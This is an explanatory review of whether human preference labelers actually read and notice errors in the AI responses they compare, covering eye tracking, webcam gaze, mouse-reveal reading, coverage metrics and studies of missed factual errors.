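# Whether preference labelers look at the errors in the responses they judge

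## What preference labelers do and what it means to inspect an error

A preference labeler is a person who reads two or more AI responses to the same prompt and says which is better. Companies and researchers who build language models, the systems behind chatbots, collect many of these choices. They use them to train models towards the kind of response people picked, and to evaluate models by counting whose responses win more often. Responses often contain mistakes, but the choice alone doesn't show whether the labeler saw them. Research on this is recent, and de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) believed their study, *Tracing How Annotators Think*, was the first to analyse how labelers read.

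### The labeling task

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes the full instructions for an NVIDIA project in which more than 6,400 labelers produced about 40,000 comparisons. Labelers saw a conversation ending in a user's request, followed by two responses from different models. The conversation averaged about 2,600 characters and each response about 1,700, so one comparison meant reading roughly a thousand words. Labelers then picked one of six answers, from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction, or declared that neither response was valid, and wrote a reason of 10 to 50 words. The guidelines also asked them to rate each response separately on correctness, clarity and three other scales, and to tick a box if it contained incorrect information. Three to five people judged every pair. Science questions went to people with relevant degrees, and code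 went to people with software engineering experience. Labelers could search the web to check facts but could not use AI tools.

Many projects ask less of their labelers. De Langis and colleagues paid crowd workers $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons, told them to read both responses carefully, and let them pick a reason from a menu: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful, or other. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), labelers gave their preference on a five-point scale and could leave the notes blank. The labelers in *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) were ordinary users of a public site who asked two anonymous models to build a website and voted for the one they preferred. The researchers kept a vote only if the user had spent between one and ten minutes with the results. The one-minute minimum excludes instant votes, but a user could easily spend that minute on only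 the top half of a page.

The layout of a labeling task can hide part of a response. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) gave labelers 450 comparisons in spreadsheets, and its instructions warned that responses might be cut off unless labelers expanded the cells. A labeler who forgot to expand a cut-off cell would not have seen the end of the response.

### From choices to a reward model

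A reward model is trained on preference labels to give each response to a prompt a single score, and developers use these scores to train or select other models. Training adjusts the reward model so that the response the labeler chose in each pair scores higher than the other. A wider gap between the two scores means a more confident prediction that a person would choose the higher-scoring response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, illustrates this with a question about who is president of South Africa. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, and the labeler preferred that reply. The labeler may have known the answer, looked it up, or simply liked the longer and more careful reply, but the training signal is the same in each case. It would also be the same if the longer reply had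 been wrong and the labeler had still chosen it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that labelers, who work under time pressure, may reward confidence in a wrong answer.

Human choices are now usually part of a larger system in which AI models do much of the labeling. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started from 40 million pairs. People labeled fewer than 500,000 of them under a strict protocol (the "gold" labels), and language models, given similar gold examples, labeled more (the "silver" labels). The researchers trained a reward model on the silver labels, tested it on the gold ones, and used its mistakes to choose which pairs to label next. After eight rounds, an automatic stage sorted the remaining tens of millions of pairs with no further human work. In *CoAct*, by Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), a model labels the cases on which its own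 judgments are consistent, and the rest go to an expert. Both designs depend heavily on a small number of human judgments, and in *CoAct* those judgments are on the difficult cases.

### How eyes take in text and images

A reader's eyes move along a line of text in jumps called saccades, about three a second, and take in almost nothing useful during them. They pick up detail during the pauses between jumps, called fixations. *Eye movements when viewing advertisements* (Higgins, Leinenger and Rayner, 2014) puts the average fixation in reading at 225 to 250 milliseconds and the average jump at seven to nine letters. A steady reader therefore covers roughly 25 characters a second and would need over two minutes to read both replies in an average NVIDIA comparison. Liu and colleagues report that their labelers spent between ten seconds and five minutes on a pair. Ten seconds is enough to read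 about 250 characters, although that minimum may well come from very short pairs.

Sharp vision covers only about the central two degrees of the visual field, which is one short word at normal type size, according to *Predictive modeling of parafoveal information processing during reading*. Vision is blurrier outside this area, but a reader of English still gets useful letter information from three or four characters to the left of the fixated point and 14 or 15 to the right. Higgins and colleagues note that readers get none from the lines above and below. So a labeler who stops reading one line before the end has not taken in the last line through peripheral vision.

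Skilled readers also skip words, about a third of them in English by the estimate in *Word skipping* (Brysbaert, Drieghe and Vitu). The figure depends on the text and the measure. People who read a whole novel for *Eye Movement Patterns in Natural Reading* skipped about 52% of words on the first pass. Readers sometimes skip a word because they have already identified it from context or from a blurred preview, but this seems to explain only a small part of skipping. *Lexical Processing Strongly Affects Reading Times But Not Skipping During Natural Reading* (Heilbron, van Haren and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1.5 million words of recorded reading. It found that a word's length and its distance from the last fixation accounted for 94% of the variation in skipping that its models could explain. Readers were more likely to look back at a skipped word if it had been hard to make out from the side.

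*Spanish Readers Skip Articles Regardless of Gender and Number Agreement* (Serrano-Carot and Angele, 2026) tested whether grammatical errors attract the eye, using a display that changed as readers' eyes moved. In side vision, Spanish readers saw an article of the wrong gender for the noun after it, like *le table* instead of *la table* in French. The study found no evidence that the mismatch changed how often they skipped the article. It slowed them only afterwards, when they spent longer on the noun. The experiments were small and did not test factual errors. But if a grammatical error next to the fixated word does not draw the eyes, a false statement in correct grammar is even less likely to.

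People look at pictures somewhat differently from how they read text, and much of the best evidence on missed errors comes from radiology. They grasp the general meaning of a scene in a single fixation and then look mainly at the parts that seem informative for their task. How much they can pick up around each fixation depends on what they are looking for. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, add that experts learn to look at less of an image. In one study of lung scans, radiologists searched on average 26% of the lung tissue, and that region held 75% of the nodules. Looking at only a small share of an image or text (low coverage) is therefore not proof of carelessness. The comparison with labeling is limited, since a false claim can appear in any sentence of a response and there may be no safe region for an expert to learn to skip.

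Asking labelers where they looked is a poor substitute for recording their eye movements. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on the 12 places they thought they had fixated. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked. People may have a better memory for a page of text they read over minutes, but a labeler's sincere claim to have read a whole response is still weak evidence that they did.

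### Three things that "inspecting" can mean

Suppose a user asks how the locks of the Panama Canal work, and one model replies:

The canal crosses high ground, so ships have to climb. A ship enters a chamber, the gates close behind it, and gravity moves water in from Gatun Lake, without pumps, until the ship floats level with the next chamber. After three steps the ship is about 26 metres above the sea. It crosses the lake and goes down through three more chambers on the far side. The canal opened to shipping in August 1924, and a larger set of locks followed in 2016.

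The reply above gets the year wrong, since the canal opened in August 1914. The other model's reply gives the right year but explains the locks in one vague sentence. If a labeler prefers the reply above, did that labeler inspect the error?

In the weakest sense, a labeler inspects an error if their eyes reach it. They may never reach a wrong date in the last paragraph of a response if the first paragraph already answers the question, because a glance at the other, vague response can be enough to decide. This is realistic, since De Langis and colleagues found that labelers often decide before they have finished a response.

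A second sense is that the reader understood what was there. A labeler can look at "1924" but register only that the canal is old, or misread the date as the 1914 they expected. People usually attend to the word they are looking at, but not always. Higgins and colleagues explain that during normal reading, attention moves to the next word shortly before the eyes do. A recording of a fixation on the date would therefore show that the labeler looked at it, but not what they took in.

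In the most demanding sense, inspecting an error means checking the statement against knowledge or a source. Here the labeler reads "1924" correctly and could repeat it a minute later, but does not know when the canal opened and does not look it up. The other reply says 1914, so comparing the two is an easy way to see that at least one is wrong. But the labeler has to read both endings to notice the conflict, and still needs memory or a source to tell which date is wrong.

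An experiment by Liu and colleagues gives some evidence of how much checking helps. The same labelers judged three sets of pairs under different conditions, and the researchers trained a reward model on each set of labels. When labelers saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had AI-written notes on what mattered in each pair, and 3.2 points under the full protocol, which required a search engine for factual claims and allowed AI assistants. The 0.4-point gain deserves little weight, because reward models trained on the three sets before the experiment already differed by up to 0.6 points. The 3.2-point gain is well above that difference, but it does not isolate the effect of fact-checking, since the protocol changed several things at once. The benchmarks also measure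 the quality of the reward model, not the number of errors caught. Still, the result suggests that labels based on careful reading alone could be a good deal better. In a related comparison on pairs with a fairly objective answer, people without AI tools matched the verified labels 81% of the time, compared with 93% for AI models guided by human-labeled examples.

### Never looked at, not noticed, or forgiven

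A labeler can also inspect the error properly and still prefer the reply with the wrong date. The labeler spots "1924", confirms that it should be 1914, and picks the reply anyway because it explains how the locks work, which is what the user asked. Some guidelines require this. Wang and colleagues give labelers the example of a question about who won the 2024 European football championship. One reply correctly names Spain but gives the wrong day and city, while the other gives the right day and city but names England. The first ranks higher despite having more mistakes, because the user wanted to know the winner.

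A labeler who prefers a flawed response may not have looked at the flaw, may have looked at it without noticing that it was wrong, or may have noticed and forgiven it. The second case includes both the labeler who misread a wrong date and the one who read it correctly but had no reason to doubt it. The label is the same in every case. Repeating the task is of limited help in telling these cases apart. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten labelers judged the same pairs again after three days and chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons, but those who switched could just as easily have done so because the choice was close as because they read the text differently.

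What a project should change depends on why the labeler let the error pass. If labelers never get to the last paragraph, plausible remedies are shorter responses, a layout that shows the whole text, or pay that allows for the time. None of these helps a labeler who read the date but could not know it was wrong. That labeler needs a search engine, or the pair needs a specialist. If the labeler noticed the error but forgave it, extra time and better tools won't change the label. If the project wants to address this, it can change the ranking rules or record errors separately from the preference, as Wang and colleagues' task does with a tick box for incorrect information.

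If a labeler ticks the box next to the wrong date, that is good evidence that they noticed the error. If they leave it empty, they may not have looked at the date, or they may have looked and not marked it as wrong. Telling these apart requires a process measure, which is a record of how the labeler reached the judgment, such as gaze, scrolling or time spent. Radiology researchers have long used gaze this way to sort missed lesions into search, recognition and decision errors.

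## Ways to record what a labeler has read

Gaze is the most direct measure of what a labeler has read, but few projects could put an eye tracker in front of every labeler. The cheaper, coarser alternatives are webcam estimates of gaze, displays that reveal text only near the cursor, ordinary mouse and scroll logs, the time a labeler spends, and what labelers remember reading. These methods differ mainly in how small a piece of text they can pick out. Checking whether a labeler looked at the wrong date in the Panama Canal reply requires a method that can pick out four characters, while a much coarser one can show whether the labeler reached the last paragraph.

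### Laboratory eye trackers

A laboratory eye tracker films the eye under infrared light, and software works out from the images where on the screen the person is looking. Drew and Williams (2017), in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, used a common tracker that takes 1,000 readings a second. Participants kept their chins on a rest 66 cm from the screen and looked at nine calibration points before each block of trials. They could start only if the tracker located their gaze to within half a degree of visual angle, which is about half a centimetre on a screen at ordinary viewing distance. The study lost 8 of its 117 participants because they could not calibrate or did not finish.

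Serrano-Carot, Angele and colleagues calculate in *Webcams can be used to study eye movements during reading* that, in 20-point type, an error of half a degree puts the recorded gaze about 1.4 letters from its true position. That is usually still inside the same word. Vertical errors are more troublesome because single-spaced lines in that type are only about two-thirds of a degree apart, so an error of half a degree can move a fixation to the next line. The error also drifts during a session as people shift position or the light changes. *Automated Fixation Error Correction to Support Eye Tracking Studies on Source Code* (2025) reports that researchers often reposition fixations by hand, which is slow and lets their expectations influence the corrections. An earlier automatic method was about 90% accurate at finding the right line of code, but 59% accurate for individual words and symbols.

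Eye-tracking equipment is expensive and an experimenter has to test people one at a time, so a laboratory can study dozens of labelers but could not cover a project the size of NVIDIA's. The text can look normal, but a chin rest and an experimenter in the room may make people read more carefully than they would at home. A fixation on a word does not always mean that the labeler read and understood it. Schotter and Dillon (2025) warn in *A beginner's guide to eye tracking for psycholinguistic studies of reading* that eye movements and mental processes do not match one to one. A reader who looks back at an earlier word may be rechecking it, correcting a jump that went too far, or taking time to think.

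### Webcam gaze estimates

Webcam software estimates gaze from ordinary video of the face, usually at 30 frames a second or fewer. The best-known free program, WebGazer, has an average error of 4.17 degrees, which is more than 12 letters in the same 20-point type. Reducing the error to 1.4 letters would require type so large that only 18 characters fit on a line.

Serrano-Carot and colleagues tested a more accurate commercial system, Labvanced, by recording 42 readers with a webcam and a laboratory tracker simultaneously. The letters were nearly one and a half degrees wide, so a sentence of about 12 words filled the screen. At that size, an average NVIDIA comparison would take about 85 screens. Gaze positions from the two devices correlated well, at 0.78 horizontally and 0.76 vertically. But the webcam's horizontal error, though close to zero on average, had a standard deviation of five degrees,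 and its vertical error averaged 3.5 degrees. The webcam also inflated dwell times. It recorded totals of about 520 to 560 milliseconds on the words of interest, compared with 300 to 340 for the laboratory tracker, probably because the noisier signal merged short fixations. A dwell-time threshold from laboratory research would therefore be too lenient for webcam data.

In a further experiment, 66 people read the same sentences at home. Their recordings were even noisier, but they reproduced the standard finding that readers spend longer on rare words than on common ones. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of fixations, so webcams can be useful for studying readers in general, but this averaging doesn't help determine whether one labeler looked at one date.

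Webcam eye-tracking works better for large regions of the screen than for small ones. *Assessing webcam-based eye-tracking during comic reading in the classroom* (Antunes, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy comparable to that of infrared systems, with lower precision and some lost data. In labeling, the two responses can serve as the large regions. For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), Chang, Gomez and colleagues ran WebGazer on the computers of crowd workers who questioned language models and judged the answers. They enlarged the text, logged gaze about ten times a second, and required a calibration accuracy of at least 70%. Even so, 39 of 83 workers fell below a threshold for either the share of their gaze that landed in the responses or the number of characters they viewed. To measure time, the team assumed that a worker whose gaze landed in a response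 stayed there for the next second. That is reasonable for comparing total time on the left and right responses, but less so for measuring time on a single word, because a person can read 25 characters in a second.

Tracking gaze with a webcam adds no equipment cost if the labeler already owns one, but the labeler has to calibrate it, sit in decent light, keep their head in position and accept a camera pointed at their face. Serrano-Carot and colleagues also had to turn away people who needed glasses. A map of gaze over individual words would look far more precise than the webcam data behind it.

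### Mouse-reveal reading

Mouse-reveal reading tracks the cursor instead of estimating gaze. The display blurs everything except a small patch around the cursor, so labelers have to move the mouse along the lines to read. Wilcox, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)*, tested the method on English passages that already had eye-tracking data. The time readers spent on each word correlated well with the eye-tracking times, and did so better than times from self-paced reading, an older method in which people press a key to bring up each piece of text. Readers sometimes stopped the cursor on individual words, much as the eyes do, and sometimes moved it along steadily, slowing down at difficult parts.

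This is good evidence that the method can measure how long people in general spend on a word, but weaker evidence that it can do so in long comparisons. According to de Langis and colleagues, psychologists had used mouse-reveal reading for only one or two sentences at a time, while the items in their own study averaged 356 words.

The method runs in a browser, so any crowd worker can take part, but it is the most intrusive of the remote options. In a pilot by de Langis and colleagues, 20 of 68 people who answered a survey mentioned the mouse tracking. Seven complained, mainly that it slowed them down, and eight liked it, some because the small window helped them concentrate. The researchers advise paying people for the extra time. Slower reading might also lead labelers to stop early, in which case the method would exaggerate how much text they normally leave unread. The method also makes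 replies harder to compare, because a labeler checking 1924 in one against 1914 in the other has to move the cursor across the screen instead of glancing.

### From cursor movements to a coverage figure

De Langis and colleagues convert cursor movements into dwell times using a procedure from Wilcox and colleagues. Suppose a labeler reads the words "The canal opened to shipping in August 1924".

1. The browser logs when the cursor enters and leaves each character. On the date, it might spend 50, 60, 55 and 45 milliseconds on the four digits.
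2. Software adds these up into a single visit to the word, here 210 milliseconds.
3. It discards visits shorter than 160 milliseconds, when the cursor was probably just passing, and visits longer than 4,000, when the reader was probably distracted.
4. It adds up the remaining visits to each word, which gives the word's dwell time.
5. Coverage is the percentage of words that pass the 160-millisecond limit.

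With invented times for the other words, the result might look like this:

| Word | Cursor visits (ms) | Dwell time (ms) | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 90 | 0 | no |
| canal | 240 | 240 | yes |
| opened | 260 | 260 | yes |
| to | 70 | 0 | no |
| shipping | 310, later 180 | 490 | yes |
| in | 60 | 0 | no |
| August | 190 | 190 | yes |
| 1924 | 210 | 210 | yes |

The cursor passed over all eight words, but only five (63%) count as covered. At an ordinary reading speed of 25 characters a second, a steadily moving cursor spends 40 milliseconds on each character, so it leaves any word of fewer than four letters too soon for the word to count. An eye tracker would not give 100% either, because readers' eyes skip "the" about half the time, according to Schotter and Dillon.

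A coverage of 50% could therefore come from a quick reader who went over every line, or from a slow one who stopped a little past the middle. The position of the uncovered words helps distinguish the two. It is normal for short words scattered through the text to be uncovered, but forty uncovered words in a row at the end of a response suggest that the labeler stopped reading. De Langis and colleagues dropped comparisons with coverage below 10%, which were 1.9% of the total. This filter removes comparisons that labelers clicked through by accident, but not those where they read only the opening.

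Researchers can change these limits. The DiLi Lab's code for the method uses 160 and 4,000 milliseconds by default, but one of its examples uses 200 and 3,000. With the example's limits, "August" would drop out of the table above and coverage would fall to 50%, so figures from two studies are comparable only if the limits match. The lab's own experiments recorded the cursor every 25 milliseconds, so a visit close to a limit could be measured as falling on either side of it.

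Discarding visits before adding them up also means that the dwell time on "1924" is zero whether the labeler passes over it twice for 120 milliseconds each time or leaves the cursor there for five seconds while trying to remember when the canal opened. The upper limit makes sense for research on ordinary reading, but here it could remove the clearest sign that the labeler doubted the date. Researchers studying errors would do better to keep the long pauses and examine them separately.

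### Ordinary mouse and scroll logs

Any labeling website can log the cursor and scroll positions while it shows the text normally. This costs almost nothing and does not disturb the labeler. The log gives the cursor's position precisely, but people use the cursor differently. Kirsh and Joy (2020), in *Exploring Pointer Assisted Reading (PAR)*, studied readers who point at words and sentences with the mouse as they read, while other people leave the cursor in a corner.

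The mouse seems to be a better proxy for gaze when responses are longer. Chang and colleagues compared the two in each session and found only a weak correlation for short responses. The correlation was strong for medium and long responses because the text overflowed its box and workers had to move the mouse there to scroll.

WebGazer may have inflated the strong correlation. It normally keeps recalibrating itself on the assumption that people look where they move and click the mouse, which could push its gaze estimates towards the cursor. A high correlation also means only that mouse and gaze moved through the text together. A cursor that stayed three lines below the reader's eyes would correlate almost perfectly with them but always be on the wrong words. For a long response, a mouse log is therefore a fair guide to how far the labeler got, but not to which words they looked at. For a short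 response, a motionless cursor is very little evidence about what the labeler read.

Scroll position is in some ways more useful than cursor position. Together with window size, it shows which lines were on the screen and for how long. A labeler who never scrolled to the last paragraph did not read it, and an eye tracker isn't needed to establish that. Scrolling to a paragraph is much weaker evidence that the labeler read it, since people can scroll to the bottom of a page in a second. A 400-character paragraph takes about 16 seconds to read at ordinary speed, so two seconds on the screen is not enough time to read it.

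### Time on task and labelers' own accounts

The total time spent on a comparison is the easiest measure to record, but also the crudest. It works best for showing that a labeler can't have read everything. For example, nobody could read both replies in an average NVIDIA comparison in 20 seconds. A long time is harder to interpret, because the labeler may have read everything, hesitated over the first paragraph, or taken a break.

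Asking labelers is also cheap, but people remember poorly where they have looked. Võ, Aizenman and Wolfe (2016) found this in *You think you know where you looked?*, the experiment described in the previous section. They tested people on natural and artificial scenes, with either a search task or a change to detect. Jarrett (2016) describes three experiments by other researchers that also found that people have almost no insight into their own eye movements.

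However, Foulsham and Kingstone (2013), in *Where have eye been?*, showed participants two sets of fixations and asked which was theirs. Participants did better than chance, even when the alternative was another person's fixations on the same picture, though that version was much harder. They may not have remembered their eye movements, since somebody who remembers a dog in the picture can work out that they probably looked at it.

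All of this research used pictures. Text has an order, so labelers may well know if they gave up halfway through a response, but they are less likely to know whether they skipped a particular sentence. They also have a reason to say they read everything, since a project might otherwise reject their work. Labelers are therefore more believable when they admit they didn't finish than when they say they read it all.

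Asking what the text said is usually better than asking where the labeler looked. Chang and colleagues asked for a short summary of each conversation and removed 24 workers after examining weak or noncommittal summaries. A summary would not reveal that a labeler had missed a date. Asking "What year did the reply give?" could, but it would also make the labeler watch for dates in the next comparison.

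### Why a missing visit is stronger evidence than a visit

With any of these recordings, the lack of a visit to a passage is fair evidence that the labeler did not inspect it, but a visit does not show that they understood it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all labelers understand a paragraph, and that a visit is recorded for 95% of those who do and 60% of those who don't. A recorded visit then raises the chance that a particular labeler understood the paragraph from 50% to 61%, while the lack of one lowers it to 11%.

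A missing visit is strong evidence that the labeler didn't read the text only if the instrument would almost certainly have recorded a visit. Mouse-reveal reading meets this condition for a whole paragraph, because the text is illegible without the cursor. It is less reliable for a single word, which a reader may skip or make out while the cursor is on the next word. An ordinary mouse log doesn't meet the condition for a response that fits on the screen, because the labeler can read it without moving the mouse.

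A visit can reveal little about what a person has taken in. In *Eye Movements, Visual Search and Scene Memory, in an Immersive Virtual Environment*, people searching virtual rooms often glanced at objects while looking for something else. When one of those objects later became the target, the number of earlier glances made no difference to how quickly they found it. Some objects were hard to find even after 10 or 20 glances.

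A longer look is only slightly better evidence that a labeler took something in. *Fixation duration on natural scenes is explained by memory encoding not processing demand* compared objects that people later mentioned in a description with objects that they had looked at but left out. Fixations averaged 293 milliseconds on the mentioned objects and 269 on the others. The difference is well established, because the comparison covered more than 86,000 fixations, but it is tiny compared with the normal variation between fixations, which last from about 150 to 500 milliseconds in reading. No cut-off based on duration could therefore separate the individual looks that registered from those that did not. Fixations are still associated with better memory overall, as *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* notes.

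The best method depends on how small the passage is and on whether the project needs evidence that the labeler looked at it or that they understood it.

| Question | Most suitable measure | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Was there time to read both responses? | Time on task | A long time does not show that the labeler was reading |
| Was the end of the response ever on the screen? | Scroll log with window size | Text on the screen may go unread |
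| How far did the labeler get in a long response? | Mouse and scroll log | Unreliable if the response needs no scrolling |
| Which of two side-by-side responses did the labeler look at more? | Webcam gaze estimate | Too inaccurate for single words or lines |
| Did the labeler reach the sentence with the error? | Mouse-reveal reading | Slows reading and may change how much people skip |
| Did the eyes land on the wrong word or date? | Laboratory eye tracker | Expensive, and needs correction for drift |
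| Did the labeler take in what the sentence said? | A question about its content | Alerts the labeler to similar details later |
| Did the labeler check whether it was true? | A log of web searches, plus the labeler's explanation | Misses checks against memory that the labeler does not mention |

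## What recordings of preference labelers show so far

At least five studies from 2025 and 2026, four using text and one using images, recorded how people read or looked at pairs of AI outputs while judging them. The two with longer texts found that labelers paid less attention to the later part of a response. None of the five checked whether labelers looked at known errors, so the evidence that labelers miss errors comes from other studies, which did not record reading.

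### How much of a response labelers read

The largest set of recordings is PreferRead, which de Langis and colleagues collected with mouse-reveal reading. They drew 1,000 pairs at random from the "helpful" part of a dataset released in 2022, leaving out the longest tenth. Each of 300 participants judged ten pairs, so every pair had three labelers. The responses averaged about 136 words, roughly half the length of those in the NVIDIA project.

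Under the 160-millisecond rule, participants covered 55% of the words in the responses and 59% of those in the prompts. The uncovered 45% of an average response would be about 60 words, but the paper also reports that participants skipped an average of 21.7 words in the response they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose, or around 16% and 11% of an average response. This suggests that labelers left far less than 45% of each response unread.

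The two figures measure different things, and the paper does not define "skipped word". It could mean a word that the cursor never touched, or one that came after the participant had stopped reading. Either would be a better measure of unread words than the 45%, which includes short words that the cursor crossed too quickly to register.

Eye-tracking also suggests that low coverage is normal. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reports laboratory eye-tracking of 24 people who read responses averaging only 58 words, shown one at a time. Their omission rate, the share of words without a recorded fixation, was about 51%. They are unlikely to have stopped halfway through such short texts. People skip many words in ordinary reading, and a tracker that takes 60 readings a second may miss or misplace some fixations, so someone who read the whole text could still have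 an omission rate near 50%.

In PreferRead, participants rarely skipped words near the start of a response and skipped more and more towards the end, especially in responses they rejected. Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern in webcam recordings of workers who asked language models about topics from Wikipedia and judged the answers to 1,336 questions, 695 of them in side-by-side comparisons. Workers reached the end of short answers quickly and reread them, but with long answers they spent more of their time on the early part and moved on slowly.

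Mouse-reveal reading and webcam recordings both suggest that labelers are least likely to look at the end of a response. This agreement is fairly convincing because the two methods have different weaknesses. The wrong date in the Panama Canal reply is in the last sentence, so labelers are more likely to miss it than an earlier error.

People also differ a lot in how they read. Chang and colleagues grouped the gaze recordings by shape and found that some workers read steadily to the end, some read up to a point and then went back, and some barely read the response at all. These recordings probably make workers look more diligent than they were, because they leave out 24 people who had done 9.4% of the tasks. The researchers removed those people after checking viewing figures and summaries. A project that recorded only preferences would have had no viewing figures to check and might have kept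 all their labels.

### Which response gets more attention

Labelers look more at the response they end up choosing. In 54% of PreferRead trials, participants went back to a section they had already left, counting only visits of at least a second. They returned to the chosen response in 38% of trials, to the rejected one in 25%, and to the prompt in 26%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% went back to their chosen response last. De Langis and colleagues think this was a final check before submitting. Participants did not re-read more when the two responses were similar in meaning, although careful comparison might seem most useful for those pairs.

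*Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) tracked the gaze of 30 people as they each compared 60 pairs of AI-made images. Each pair appeared with a prompt, and viewers chose the image they preferred. They took an average of 11 seconds and divided their gaze about evenly until the last second, when it moved towards the image they were about to choose. They also looked at the chosen image slightly longer overall, for 2.30 seconds compared with 2.13. Gaze measures predicted the choice 68% of the time, even without the location of the last fixation.

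Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that readers spent more time per word on rejected responses, which seems to contradict PreferRead. The effect was small, and "rejected" referred to the original dataset's labels, not the readers' own choices. The two findings may also be compatible, because a labeler can spend longer on awkward sentences in a poor response and still stop reading it early.

For short texts, gaze data only slightly improves predictions of what people prefer. *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents GREAT, a dataset of eye movements from 38 students reading pairs of passages that averaged 65 words. A model that used only the text predicted the students' strong preferences 60.1% of the time, and adding the best combination of gaze measures raised this to 63.9%. The students spent about 21 seconds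 on each passage, which is enough to read all of it, so these results are weak evidence of how people read a response of several hundred words.

None of this establishes whether attention affects the choice. Chang and colleagues found that the more of a response workers read, the more likely they were to prefer it. The researchers think people tend to finish a response they like, but people may also come to like a response because they have read more of it.

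A labeler who skips the end of the rejected response can miss evidence of an error in the other one, even if any error in the skipped text would only be another reason for the rejection. In the Panama Canal comparison, the vaguer reply gives the correct year, so a labeler who stops reading it early loses the easiest clue that 1924 is wrong. Skipping is more directly a problem in the chosen response, because its errors become part of the preferred example in the training data. Participants skipped an average of 15.6 words of the chosen response, which is more than enough to contain a false sentence such as the eight-word "The canal opened to shipping in August 1924."

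### Does partial reading make labels worse?

De Langis and colleagues found that labelers who agreed about a pair of responses had covered 58% of the words, while those who disagreed had covered 57%, a difference that chance could easily explain. They concluded that skimming does not necessarily harm label quality, but warned that labelers who skip the end could overlook something relevant.

This result may mean that labelers often don't need to read both responses in full to choose between them. If one response answers the question in its first paragraph and the other misunderstands it, the remaining paragraphs will rarely change the choice. Stopping there saves the labeler time and loses little, at least if the labels are only meant to record which response is more helpful.

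Labelers might instead agree because they have the same blind spots. If most of them skip the ending, they will miss the same errors there and still agree with one another. They may also rely on the same shortcuts. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that labelers under time pressure may judge by superficial features, and that when a response has both strengths and weaknesses, they may go by whichever aspect stands out. For example, two labelers who are both impressed by a confident tone can agree without checking the facts.

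PreferRead measured how far two labelers focused on the same words, on a scale from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (exactly the same words). The overlap was only 0.16 for labelers who agreed and 0.13 for those who disagreed, but this does not rule out shared blind spots. Two people who each covered a random 55% of the words would overlap by about 0.38, so the measure seems to include far fewer words than coverage does. Two labelers can also focus on different words near the beginning and both skip the end.

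High agreement doesn't show that labelers noticed an error, because they can agree on a bad choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of labelers prefer the Panama Canal reply with the wrong date if they stop before the last sentence, but only 30% prefer it if they notice the error. Two labelers who both stop early will make the same choice 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Two who both notice the error will agree only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), even though they know more about what they are judging.

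Comparing coverage in this way could also hide an effect of careless skimming. When one response is obviously better, labelers have less need to read on and are more likely to agree, so easy pairs would link low coverage with high agreement. If careless skimming also caused some disagreement, the two effects could cancel out and leave averages as close as 58% and 57%. Agreement in PreferRead was only 59%, when chance would give about 50%, so a difference would be hard to detect.

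The recordings may show when labelers are uncertain. In PreferRead, labelers who disagreed read more slowly and were more likely to go back and forth between the two responses. In the image study, Papadopoulos and colleagues counted how often viewers switched between images and could tell high-confidence choices from the rest 66% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common answer. A project could use such switching to find pairs that need another opinion. But switching doesn't necessarily mean poor inspection, since a labeler who has just found an error in the otherwise better response has a good reason to look at both again.

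### Labels that overlook factual errors

To find out whether labelers miss errors, researchers need correct answers that don't depend on the labelers. To get them, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had a model write two long factual responses to each prompt, then added factual errors to one of them by hand. Three non-expert labelers judged every pair. They declared a tie 18% of the time. When they picked a side, they chose the response without the added errors 76.83% of the time.

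With ties included in the total, labelers chose the correct response in about 63% of judgments and the one with planted errors in 19%. Some of the correct choices must have been lucky. If labelers who picked a side without noticing an error were guessing at random, they would have been right as often as wrong, so another 19% of judgments were correct by chance and only about 44% reflected a noticed error.

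This estimate is rough because the coin-toss assumption may well be wrong. The two responses also differed in other ways, so some labelers may have noticed an error and still preferred the response that contained it, while others may have chosen the correct response for its style. The errors could be found, however. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, picked the correct response in about 81% of the same pairs with a tool that checked claims by web search.

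People also overlook errors when finding them is the whole task. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) compared errors marked by language models with errors marked by crowd workers who had passed a qualification test. The researchers checked which of the models' marks were correct. Only 51% of the correctly marked text overlapped with anything the crowd workers had marked, or 24% under a stricter rule. The researchers also checked a sample of 108 of the crowd workers' marks and accepted only 45% as errors.

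*Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports similar results. Two people marked errors in the same set of longer summaries, one making 176 marks and the other 154, but only about a third of their marks overlapped. At least one of them must often have missed an error or marked something that was fine. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural and linguistic errors, had two native speakers mark each response and used two AI models to propose errors that the speakers might have missed.

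People can still disagree about a response's accuracy after searching online. In a small follow-up experiment, Chang and colleagues asked experienced crowd workers to look things up online before rating responses from a small language model, because its errors were hard to spot at first glance. Two workers' ratings of the same responses for factual accuracy correlated only weakly, at 0.33 for one set and 0.15 for another.

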